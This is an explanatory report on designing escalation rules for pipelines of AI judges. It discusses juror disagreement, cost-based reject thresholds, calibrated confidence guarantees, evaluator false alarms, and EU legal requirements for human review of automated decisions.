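| State | Verdicts | Reasons | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent agreement | Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent disagreement | Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
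| Convergent disagreement | Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about items on which the jurors reasoned alike but reached different verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak tested the four states as a trigger by checking how well the states picked out the quarter of items with the most human disagreement. They used AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random item from that quarter above a random item from the rest (0.5 is guessing). The states scored 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the difference between the reasons alone and 0.66 for vote entropy. A classifier trained on human ratings of 200 other items scored 0.73.

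So the reasons help, but not much. The method also relies on some labelled data, because the researchers chose the 0.72 similarity threshold using 200 items with human ratings. The results were much the same when they repeated the test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3 as jurors.

People disagreed far more about items on which the jurors agreed for similar reasons than about items on which they agreed for different reasons. This is the opposite of what we would expect if similar reasons made a unanimous verdict safer. The first group had only 41 items, but an earlier test on 600 items found the same order. Perhaps a verdict is safer to release when several different arguments support it.

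The larger problem is that jurors split too often for reviewers to handle every case. With five jurors and two possible verdicts, an item that fails the four-of-five test must have split three to two, and 762 of the 1,000 items did. Even if those 762 included all 250 of the most disputed items, two-thirds of the reviewers' work would go to the others. However, the sample was stratified, and a panel would probably split less often on ordinary traffic, where most posts are harmless.

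The panel's design also produces many of the splits, because its prompts steer the jurors toward different judgments. With five identical prompts, the four-state method lost its advantage over simply comparing the reasons. Different prompts do not always produce much variation, however. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* reports little variation among models prompted to imitate individual experts using the experts' own writing, and much more among models from different companies. A platform can therefore raise or lower its escalation rate by changing the prompts or models, even if the posts stay the same.

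Escalating only convergent disagreement would cut the reviewers' load from 762 items to 127. But human disagreement was nearly as high on the 635 items this would leave out, so the pipeline still needs a way to handle them.

### A conflict of values or a missing fact

In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose a default action for each pattern of agreement among jurors. When the jurors agree on a verdict, the pipeline releases it, and keeps the range of explanations if their reasons differ. When both verdicts and reasons differ, the pipeline looks for more context or runs another round of discussion. It sends the case to a person by default only when the jurors give similar reasons but reach different verdicts. High risk or a legal requirement can override any of these defaults.

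The proposal sensibly distinguishes disagreements that more evidence could resolve from those it couldn't. If the jurors split over the screenshot because they can't tell whether the woman is condemning the slur or enjoying it, her earlier posts might answer that, and the pipeline can fetch them without a reviewer. If they all accept that she is condemning it but still disagree over whether to display the slur, no further document will settle that, so the case needs a person with the authority to choose.

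If the same conflict recurs, it should probably go to whoever writes the platform's policy, whose decision can cover all similar posts.

The two kinds of split are hard to tell apart. Wawer and Chudziak call convergent disagreement "the signature of irreducible value pluralism", but they withdraw most of that claim when they discuss an example. In it, a post complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were "destroying everything we built". The jurors concerned with harm and community norms wanted to remove it, while those concerned with free expression and the law wanted to keep it. Both sides cited the same features of the post, which fits a conflict of values. But nobody could tell who "these people" were, and the conversation around the post was missing, so the jurors may have disagreed because they lacked information.

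The researchers conclude that their method can't determine which explanation is right. A juror may write its reasons to justify a verdict it has already reached, and the similarity score compares only the wording. The human ratings can't determine this either, because raters also disagree when context is missing or when one of them is careless. The method can, however, find posts that people are likely to dispute.

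In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked jurors whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. More searching can make up for insufficient evidence, but it can't remove a conflict when evidence for both sides is already present. The instructions described the *conflicting* verdict in detail and demonstrated it three times, yet a three-juror panel still picked a side on 28 of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting.

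One of those claims was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but qualified this for people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel returned *refutes* with an average confidence of 0.96. If the three jurors were unanimous, a disagreement rule would have released this false consensus without human review.

Asking directly whether the evidence conflicted worked better. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked newer models only whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them gave usable results. Each answered yes for about two-thirds of the conflicting claims on which it had earlier picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of the claims on which picking a side had been correct. A pipeline could add that question and escalate when the answer is yes, although it would still miss disputes about values where the facts are agreed.

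### Disputed cases and costly mistakes

Even a perfect detector of contested posts might not find the posts on which a mistake would do the most damage. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested this on 142,658 online comments with a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of text. The model's confidence in its main verdict was useless for finding the comments that divided human raters, with an AUROC of 0.46. Yadav therefore also had the model judge six specific kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measured its uncertainty across the six answers, which gave an AUROC of 0.75.

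When the aim was to reduce the losses from wrong decisions, the ranking reversed. The six-question signal did no better than escalating at random, and the model's plain confidence did best. Suppose that wrongly leaving a toxic comment up counts as a loss of 5, wrongly removing a harmless one as a loss of 1, and a review as a loss of 0.5. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as a review, so sending it to a person saves nothing even though disagreement is at its highest. A platform that wants people to settle contested questions therefore needs a different trigger from one that wants to avoid the most harmful mistakes, and the second platform has to base its threshold on the losses.

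The six questions also had to suit the material. On the hate-speech collection that Wawer and Chudziak used, the same signal fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Yadav attributes this to the change of subject, since questions about kinds of toxicity don't match what people dispute about hate speech.

### A fraud rule that escalated two cases in sixty

Wawer and Chudziak's panel split on three-quarters of its items. The disagreement rule in Sharma (2026), *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, had the opposite problem and sent hardly anything to a person. A conventional classifier gave each simulated mobile payment a fraud score from 0 to 1. An agent running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B then investigated 60 payments with mid-range scores, half of them fraudulent. It could look up the classifier's score, the accounts involved and similar past payments before returning *fraud*, *not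 fraud* or *escalate*.

The agent was right on 39 payments, while treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud would have been right on 43. The two disagreed on eight payments, and the classifier was right on six of those. In all eight, the classifier's score indicated fraud, but the agent cleared the payment because it looked more like a legitimate past example than a fraudulent one. The agent never chose *escalate*, so Sharma added an external rule that would send a payment to a person if the agent and the classifier disagreed and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65.

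The rule escalated two of the 60 payments, and the agent had been wrong on both. Two cases are a very small sample, and Sharma wrote the rule after seeing these same 60 results. The other 58 verdicts went out automatically, and 19 of them were wrong.

Four of the 19 errors got through because the rule ignored disagreements when the classifier's score was close to 0.5. Escalating all eight disagreements would have caught those four as well, but a person would also have had to review two payments that the agent had judged correctly. In the other 15, the agent and the classifier had agreed on the wrong verdict.

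## The view that measured error and cost should set the threshold

No disagreement rule could have caught the 15 wrong verdicts on which Sharma's agent and classifier agreed. On a third view, such misses come from using disagreement as a proxy for error. Split verdicts are worth reviewing only because they are more often wrong, and a platform can measure its error rate by running the pipeline on past cases that people have already decided.

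The most contested posts are also not always those where a mistake does the most harm, as Yadav's experiment showed. If a panel is unanimous about a post that reveals somebody's home address, a disagreement rule releases the verdict without human review, even if one in ten past unanimous verdicts on such posts was wrong and a mistake could get someone hurt.

A split between the judges also doesn't show whether a person would do better. Some cases are so hard that a reviewer is as likely to be wrong as the pipeline, and escalating them costs money without reducing the error rate.

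### Chow's rule with a fallible reviewer

Researchers in pattern recognition faced the same problem long before language models. A machine that reads printed characters can guess at a smudged one or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting cases and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, which chooses the action with the lower expected loss.

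The rule for a verdict pipeline needs four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the machine's verdict is wrong.
- *h* is the chance that the decision is still wrong after a person has reviewed it.
- *C* is the cost of a wrong decision.
- *r* is the cost of a review.

Releasing the machine's verdict has an expected cost of *p* × *C*. Escalating costs *r* for the review, plus *h* × *C* for the mistakes that remain. Escalation is therefore cheaper when *pC* > *r* + *hC*, or

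*p* − *h* > *r*/*C*

Suppose that an error costs 200, a review costs 10, and reviewers get 5% of these cases wrong. Then *r*/*C* is 0.05, and a case should go to a person when *p* is above 0.10. At *p* = 0.12, releasing the verdict costs 24 on average, while reviewing it costs 20, made up of 10 for the review and an average of 10 for reviewer errors. At *p* = 0.08, releasing costs 16, which is less than the cost of reviewing. If reviewers never made mistakes, the threshold would fall to 0.05.

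The cost of an error often depends on its direction. Suppose that wrongly keeping a post costs 200 and wrongly removing one costs 40. Escalation is then justified only if the gap between *p* and *h* exceeds 0.05 for a *keep* verdict or 0.25 for a *remove* verdict. When three independent jurors who are each right 80% of the time split, *p* is 0.2 and the gap is 0.15. A 2–1 vote to keep should therefore go to a reviewer and a 2–1 vote to remove should not, whereas a rule based on disagreement would escalate both.

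Subtracting *h* matters most on very hard cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this, with a stronger model in the reviewer's place. The first judge was JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text, and the second was GPT-6 Astra. The paper grouped benchmark questions by how many of 13 other models got them wrong. On the 311 questions that at least ten of those models got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 were each right only 9.6% of the time. JEV's chance of error was about 90%, but a second opinion gained nothing on average. (Many of the official answers to those questions are doubtful.) On questions that six to nine models got wrong, GPT-6 was 15 percentage points more accurate than JEV, so escalation would be worthwhile whenever a second opinion cost less than 15% of what an error costs.

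A platform has to measure *h* on the kind of case its human reviewers will receive and under the conditions in which they will work. If they see the machine's verdict and simply follow it, *h* equals *p* and no review is worth its cost.

*C*, the cost of a wrong decision, is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. If a platform can only place it between 50 and 1,000, and a review costs 10, the threshold for *p* − *h* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20. Many researchers avoid estimating *C* by fixing an acceptable error rate and releasing as many verdicts as that rate allows. Li and colleagues do this, and note that if the costs were known, their ratio would set the threshold instead.

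### Estimating the chance of error

The rule also needs a value of *p* for each new case, and the obvious source is the judge's own confidence. A program can read the probability that the model gave its verdict, or ask the model how sure it is. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested both measures by having GPT-4-turbo, then one of the strongest models, pick the better of two texts. Both were badly overconfident. On pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72% of the time, and the probability it gave its verdicts differed from the actual rate of agreement by an average of 22 percentage points.

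A method called simulated annotators gave better estimates. For each of five human raters, the model is given a few of that rater's past choices and predicts what the rater would pick on a new case. The average of the five predictions gives both a verdict and a confidence. If the predicted probabilities of *keep* for the screenshot are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.71, so the verdict is *keep* and the estimate of *p* is 0.29.

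With this method, GPT-4-turbo's average miss fell from 22 points to 9.5 on chatbot answers and from 20 to 4 on summaries. But the method's name slightly overstates the role of imitating real people. With the same examples but randomly assigned rater choices, the misses were still only 11 and 8 points. So about three-quarters or more of the improvement came from varying the prompt and averaging the results, and the rest came from imitation.

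Newer judges can give useful confidence scores without this machinery. On three public benchmarks, JEV was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when it was 1. But when Li and colleagues asked JEV and two GPT models to check general chatbot responses with no reference text to compare them against, the three matched the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, though their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence was no higher on the verdicts it got right than on those it got wrong, so no threshold could have separated them.

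*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

### Turning confidence into a guarantee

In Jung and colleagues' method, selective evaluation, a judge decides only the cases on which its confidence passes a threshold. They set that threshold using labelled cases rather than taking the confidence figures at face value. The user first chooses a target, for example that released verdicts should match the majority of human raters at least 90% of the time, and how sure to be of meeting it, say 90% again. The researchers then set aside a calibration set, typically 500 cases with known human verdicts.

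They start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. A program counts the calibration cases on which the judge is at least that confident, and the errors among them. The raw error rate isn't a safe guide, because a judge that is wrong 15% of the time can look much better on a small sample. The program therefore computes an upper limit, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 10% of the time. If there are no errors in *n* cases, the limit is the value of *R* that solves

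(1 − *R*)ⁿ = 0.1

With no errors in 22 cases, *R* is just under 10%. Getting it just under 5% takes 45 cases with no errors. A single error raises the number of cases needed for the 10% limit from 22 to 38. A judge that rarely reaches high confidence may therefore fail the test only because too few calibration cases pass the threshold.

If the limit is below 10%, the program tries a slightly lower threshold. It continues until the limit goes above 10%, then keeps the last threshold that passed. The order matters because each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a threshold that is too lenient. If somebody tested fifty thresholds and kept the most lenient one that passed, there would be many chances for a bad one to pass by luck. When the program works down from the strictest, it can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

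Cases below the threshold go to a stronger model before they go to a person. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged first. GPT-3.5 took the cases below Mistral-7B's threshold, and GPT-4-turbo took those that also fell below GPT-3.5's. The program calibrates each model's threshold only on the cases that earlier models left undecided. With three models, there are three chances for a threshold to pass by chance, so each model gets a third of the 10% allowance. A model then needs at least 33 confident calibration cases without an error, instead of 22, before it can decide anything.

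In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a judge search the web for evidence and try again when it is unsure whether an answer is factually correct. The system flags the case for human review only if the judge is still unsure. The second attempt needs its own threshold. Trying every pair of thresholds brings back the risk that one passes by luck, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs tried.

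### How well the guarantee held

The first test in *Trust or Escalate* used pairs of summaries of online posts. The researchers randomly split the data into calibration and test cases 1,000 times and checked how often the released verdicts met the 90% target.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo decides when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
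| GPT-4-turbo, with a threshold set by the raw error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, with thresholds set by the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows have nearly the same coverage, so using the upper limit reduced coverage very little here, although the comparison is imperfect because the models differ. GPT-4-turbo made fewer than half of the decisions in the last row. The models are obsolete, but the method works with any judge that gives a confidence score.

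A pipeline run this way would leave 44% of the cases to people, and those would be the hard ones. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human ratings per case on a set of chatbot answers. On average, 90% of the raters sided with the majority on the cases that the models decided, and 82% did on the cases that the models declined. If the right answer is whatever most raters would say, a single reviewer would be wrong on roughly 18% of the declined cases. Raising *h* from 0.05 to 0.18 raises the threshold in the worked example from 0.10 to 0.23.

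The search for a threshold works well only if higher confidence scores go with fewer errors. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, later found cases where they did not. They replaced the simple average of simulated annotators with a small neural network. Its inputs are the probabilities the judge gives when it sees different selections of the raters' past choices. In training, the network gets pairs of cases, one on which the judge agreed with people and one on which it didn't, and learns to score the first higher by a clear margin.

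Tests of the network covered four datasets and two cascades of newer open models, with a target of 85% agreement. In all eight settings, the network raised the share of runs that met the target by 2.5 to 9.3 percentage points over simulated annotators, with the same or slightly higher coverage. The procedure is supposed to meet the target in 90% of runs, but even with the network it reached that rate in only two of the eight settings. In the worst setting, which used ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, it met the target in 43% of runs.

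Some of that shortfall may be noise, since a judge whose true error rate is just inside the limit will exceed it on some test samples. But a drop from 90% to 43% is probably too large to be noise alone, so a platform should test its threshold on fresh labelled cases before relying on the guarantee.

The confidence scores become even less reliable when a judge has many options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared a judge's agreement with people at different confidence thresholds and counted how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement. When Qwen2.5-72B chose the best of five summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons. With twenty summaries, it happened in 34%. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was no guide at all. Having the judge draw up a shortlist and then choose from it removed most of the problem.

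### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation treats the calibration cases and the new cases as independent draws from the same source. If a platform calibrates in March and an election campaign brings new slang in October, the limit set in March may no longer hold. Modest changes can be harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots, tested on answers from another, and still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. A new rulebook or a coordinated spam campaign could change the cases far more than switching chatbots did.

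Repeated cases cause a less obvious problem. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The datasets contain many attempts at each task, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In one dataset, 512 attempts at 32 web tasks carried about as much information as 39 independent cases. The standard calculation treated every attempt as independent and approved automatic decisions on 98% of them. When the researchers redrew the set of tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the agreed limit 17.5% of the time, although the method was supposed to keep this to 5%. Moderation queues have the same structure when hundreds of users report copies of one meme.

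The proposed remedy is to resample whole tasks when estimating how much the error rate could vary. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the new method violated its guarantee in at most 1% of trials and approved about as many automatic decisions as the standard method.

It also showed that some strong models suit this job poorly. With an error limit of 10%, four of six set-ups that used large commercial models could not safely automate any of the decisions they were tested on. GPT-5.6 Sol could automate 70% of decisions on a collection of web tasks but none on a collection of customer-service-style dialogues with tools. A small model that Gan and colleagues had trained for the purpose could automate 59% on the web tasks and 30% on the dialogues. The threshold depends only on how a judge ranks the cases, so fixing a poor ranking requires a different judge, and rescaling the confidence figures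 can't help.

Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average error rate across released verdicts. Suppose a pipeline releases 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them on posts that quote abuse. If it gets 40 of those 100 wrong and 30 of the other 900, its overall error rate is 7%, within a 10% limit. But people who quote abuse they have received would get a wrong decision 40% of the time.

Li and colleagues had this problem when they chose one threshold for a mixture of ordinary and difficult comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the pipeline was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on the ordinary comparisons but 4.8 points less accurate on the difficult ones. They had chosen the threshold using 96 labelled cases, only 32 of them difficult.

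For a later test, they chose a separate threshold for each of two new kinds of work, using 100 labelled cases per kind and a cautious limit like Jung's. On 570 new cases, the pipeline matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it had to escalate 74% of the cases to do so.

### Reviewer time as a budget

Chow's rule assumes that a platform can buy as many reviews as it wants at a fixed price. In practice, the review team has limited hours. If 300 cases a day pass the threshold and the team can review 100, it makes sense to rank the cases by the loss a review would prevent, (*p* − *h*) × *C*, and review the top 100.

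The platform can estimate the value of another reviewer from the lowest-priority case that still gets reviewed. If an error costs 200 and *p* − *h* is 0.15 for that case, the next review would prevent an expected loss of nearly 30. If a review costs 10, the platform should hire more reviewers.

If some reviews take longer than others, the ranking should use the expected loss prevented per minute. A four-minute review that prevents an expected loss of 20 (5 per minute) should come before a 20-minute review that prevents an expected loss of 40 (2 per minute).

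Gan and colleagues also measure the benefits of automation in time. If each review takes six minutes, their small judge would save about 59 hours of reading per thousand attempts on the web tasks and 30 on the dialogues. Nearly all of this saving comes from attempts the judge marks as failures. It could rarely certify a success within the error limit, so people would still have to read most of the attempts that appeared to have worked.

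False alarms use up the same budget. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Its 21 automated evaluators each look for one kind of fault in the tools' replies, such as a factual error, excessive praise or a mishandled disclosure of self-harm. A separate system moderates conversations live. The evaluators run afterwards, and analysts read what they flag to decide whether the product needs to change.

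Over six months the evaluators recorded 140,000 failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. After a supplier updated the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the share of replies that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. It took the team time to establish that the replies had not got worse.

The team made three changes:

1. Most evaluators now run the same model on a reply up to five times, and raise a main alert only if every run fails the reply. The first pass ends the process, so a good reply usually costs only one run.
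2. Each evaluator uses whichever model suited its task best.
3. The instructions reserve a failing verdict for clear and serious faults. Three phrases of praise close together used to count as excessive. Now there must be at least five, and they must visibly crowd out the educational content.

The team compared the old and new versions on 2,482 invented conversations designed to be difficult. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real faults among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.6% to 49%. If a review costs 10, finding one real fault used to cost about 1,670 in analysts' time and now costs about 20. If an undetected fault costs 200, only the new system is worth running.

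The size of the improvement is uncertain. The team tuned the evaluators on the same conversations it used to measure them, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand.

The repeated runs also seem to have helped less than the new instructions. When the team changed only the number of runs, from one to three, flags from three of the most important evaluators fell by about 40%. If the runs had made independent mistakes, those false alarms would have almost disappeared, so the model must often have made the same mistake in more than one run. Five of the 21 evaluators still use a single run, and one of these, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11% of the conversations to flagging none.

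### What a stricter rule can miss

MagicSchool's rule is the opposite of escalating every split. A single passing verdict keeps a reply out of the main queue, and the system records split cases at a lower priority. This saves time when most flags are false, but it can hide real faults. If each run has an 80% chance of noticing a subtle fault, and the runs err independently, three runs will all notice it 51% of the time, and five runs will all notice it only 33% of the time.

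Softer instructions carry a similar risk. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined a judge that checks database queries a system writes from questions. In a set of cases the judge had flagged, it had wrongly failed 77% of the sound ones. Revised prompts removed most false alarms of one common type, but every revision passed more than half of the faulty cases.

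To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues built a second test set of 570 severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. Some came from models prompted to fail. Team members wrote the most sensitive ones largely by hand, and people reviewed every case in the set. The team rejected any version of a critical evaluator that missed one of its cases. One version of the student-safety evaluator failed because it passed a reply that answered a distressed student's academic question but ignored the distress.

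All 21 final evaluators caught every severe failure in their sets. Before the changes, the weakest had caught 73%. But a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74%, by the same kind of calculation that Jung and colleagues use. The team had also dropped every borderline case from the set, so the test doesn't measure how many subtle faults the evaluators now miss.

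Rohlfs and colleagues accept that risk because their evaluators only guide later changes to the product. They say the same rule would be wrong for front-line moderation, where a missed failure could reach a student before anyone looked at it.

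## The view that some verdicts need a person whatever the jurors say

If a panel makes fewer mistakes than the available reviewers, *p* is smaller than *h*, and under Chow's rule no case should ever go to a person, even when somebody loses their home because of the verdict. Many people would reject that consequence. On the fourth view, institutions owe the people affected by some decisions a human decision-maker, however accurate the panel is.

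Suppose a council uses a panel to decide requests for emergency housing, and its rules require two years' unbroken residence. A man applies who has lived in the district all his life, apart from four months last year when he moved away to nurse his dying mother. All three jurors return *refuse*. That verdict is correct under the council's rules and would be marked correct against any calibration set of past decisions, so a more accurate panel would also refuse him. He needs somebody who can listen to him and has the authority to set the rule aside. If the refusal stands, that person should also have to defend it.

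If the council told the jurors to make exceptions in deserving cases, it would be giving them the power to set aside its rules, and nobody in the pipeline would be accountable for how they used it.

### Four grounds for reserving a decision

One reason to require a person is that the harm from a wrong verdict may be severe or hard to undo. Chow's rule already accounts for severity through the cost of an error. If a review costs 10 and an error costs 100,000, the rule escalates any case where the reviewer's chance of error is more than 0.01 percentage points below the panel's. But it still doesn't escalate cases where the reviewer is no more accurate than the panel.

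When a person should review a verdict depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. A platform that wrongly removes the screenshot can restore it the next day, so a reviewer can wait for the woman to complain. Somebody has to review a demolition order before it takes effect, because a council can't restore a demolished house.

A legal right to a human decision depends on how the decision affects a person, not on how likely the verdict is to be wrong. The lawyer Thomas Helbing connects the EU's version with human dignity in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, and describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". On that reasoning, a verdict made by a machine alone can wrong the person it concerns even if it is correct.

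Accountability is a separate reason to require a person. An AI juror can give reasons for a verdict, but nobody can discipline it or take away its licence. People can sue the company running the pipeline and regulators can fine it, which seems to provide enough accountability for many commercial decisions. The argument for a named person is stronger where the decision belongs to a profession or a public office, as a judge's or a doctor's does.

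The last ground for requiring a person is lack of precedent. The calibration set contains nothing like the first case of its kind, so nobody has measured *p* for it, and a unanimous vote may be a false consensus. A person who decides such a case is also partly making a rule for later ones. This ground weakens once the institution has made a few hundred similar decisions and can measure the panel's error rate. Better models may also weaken the argument from severity, but they would not remove a legal right or make anyone accountable for the outcome.

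### What EU law requires

The best-known right of this kind is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article remains in force in the EU, but the UK has replaced it with its own Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

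An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person keeps at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. A national law that authorises automation must contain safeguards, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads as including the same rights.

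A request from the person affected can trigger escalation, whatever the vote or the confidence score. That person may also know something the jurors didn't, such as why four months are missing from a residence record.

Removing a single post probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The woman with the screenshot could rely on another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Under its Article 20, all but the smallest online platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, and may not decide them solely by automated means.

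The CJEU considered what counts as a "decision" in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

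The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. On those facts, the CJEU held that the score played "a determining role" and that producing it was itself a decision under Article 22. A narrower reading would have let companies avoid the article by splitting the work between an agency that could say it had decided nothing and a lender that could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

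*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed for human oversight. These include systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether requiring awareness is enough, and whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly.

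For most systems, then, Article 14 requires that a person can intervene, without requiring a person to decide every case. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This escalation depends on the stakes and applies however confident the system is. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are arguably the uses where a wrong match does the most harm.

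As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

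### When a person merely signs

Suppose a bank's panel recommends refusing 300 loan applications a day, and one officer signs all the refusals. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each.

Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the panel's aggregate verdict probably counts as the decision, because it settles the outcome in almost every case. Article 22 would therefore still apply despite the officer's signature. The bank would need one of the article's three exceptions, and applicants would normally be able to ask for a genuine human review.

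This is an inference, since the ruling does not deal with a reviewer who merely signs. SCHUFA also involved two companies, and the court reasoned partly that the lender lacked the information to explain the agency's score. A bank that runs its own panel has that information, so a court would have to rely more on the general concern about evasion, or find directly that a decision with a token signature is "based solely on automated processing".

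A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the signature is a formality, because a careful officer would also sign nearly everything if the panel were excellent. A court would probably want to know whether the officer read the files and had the time and authority to disagree.

Compliance with Article 14 depends more on whether the officer has the means to intervene. A screen that shows only a verdict and an "approve" button would probably fail the article's requirements. If the officer had a working override but never used it, the system might satisfy Article 14 while the bank still breached Article 22.

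### An arbitrator who may rewrite the draft

The rules of the American Arbitration Association, which administers private alternatives to court proceedings, require a human decision-maker. In November 2025 the association opened its "AI Arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and it has since added commercial disputes. Both parties must agree to use the tool. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as a multi-agent architecture, although the association's rules treat it as a single arbitrator and contain no mention of a vote among jurors.

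The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its *AI Arbitrator* page describe the process:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, then check and comment on the AI's summaries.
2. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the AI's summary of the key issues. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
3. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages and costs.
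4. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and then signs the award.

Every case therefore reaches a person, so the pipeline's coverage is zero. On paper, the arbitrator has the widest possible power, but the rules call the AI's output a "preliminary decision", and the arbitrator starts from that draft.

The association defends the human role mainly on grounds of accountability, arguing in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* that AI does not bring professional responsibility or institutional accountability in the way a human arbitrator does. Lack of precedent may also have been a reason at first. When asked in October 2025 whether the tool suited complex or subjective cases, the association answered "Not yet" in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

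The arbitrator is accountable, but only to a limited extent. The arbitrator must disclose conflicts of interest, and a party can object on grounds such as bias and get a replacement. The AI selects both the original arbitrator and the replacement. The parties agree that neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for anything connected with the case, and that they won't call either to testify about it. Once the arbitrator has issued the award, the rules allow only corrections of clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The arbitrator can depart from the AI's draft, but a party who thinks the arbitrator misjudged the evidence has no further hearing on the merits under these rules.

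The parties also can't tell how much the arbitrator changed, because they never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for their feedback. The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and 20–25% faster resolution, but its product page doesn't give a figure for how often arbitrators alter a draft. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* points out that an arbitrator who rereads the underlying documents gives up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

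### Green's objection and the reply

A required reviewer can also make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rested on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argued from the evidence that people are often unable to do what the policies ask of them. The requirement then legitimises a faulty or controversial system without correcting it, and helps the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

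Without the officer, for example, the bank might have to show regulators that its panel is accurate enough to refuse people loans. If the officer signs every refusal, the bank can instead say that a human made each decision, and blame the officer when one is wrong. That undermines the argument from accountability in particular, since the person who answers for the outcome may have had almost no control over it.

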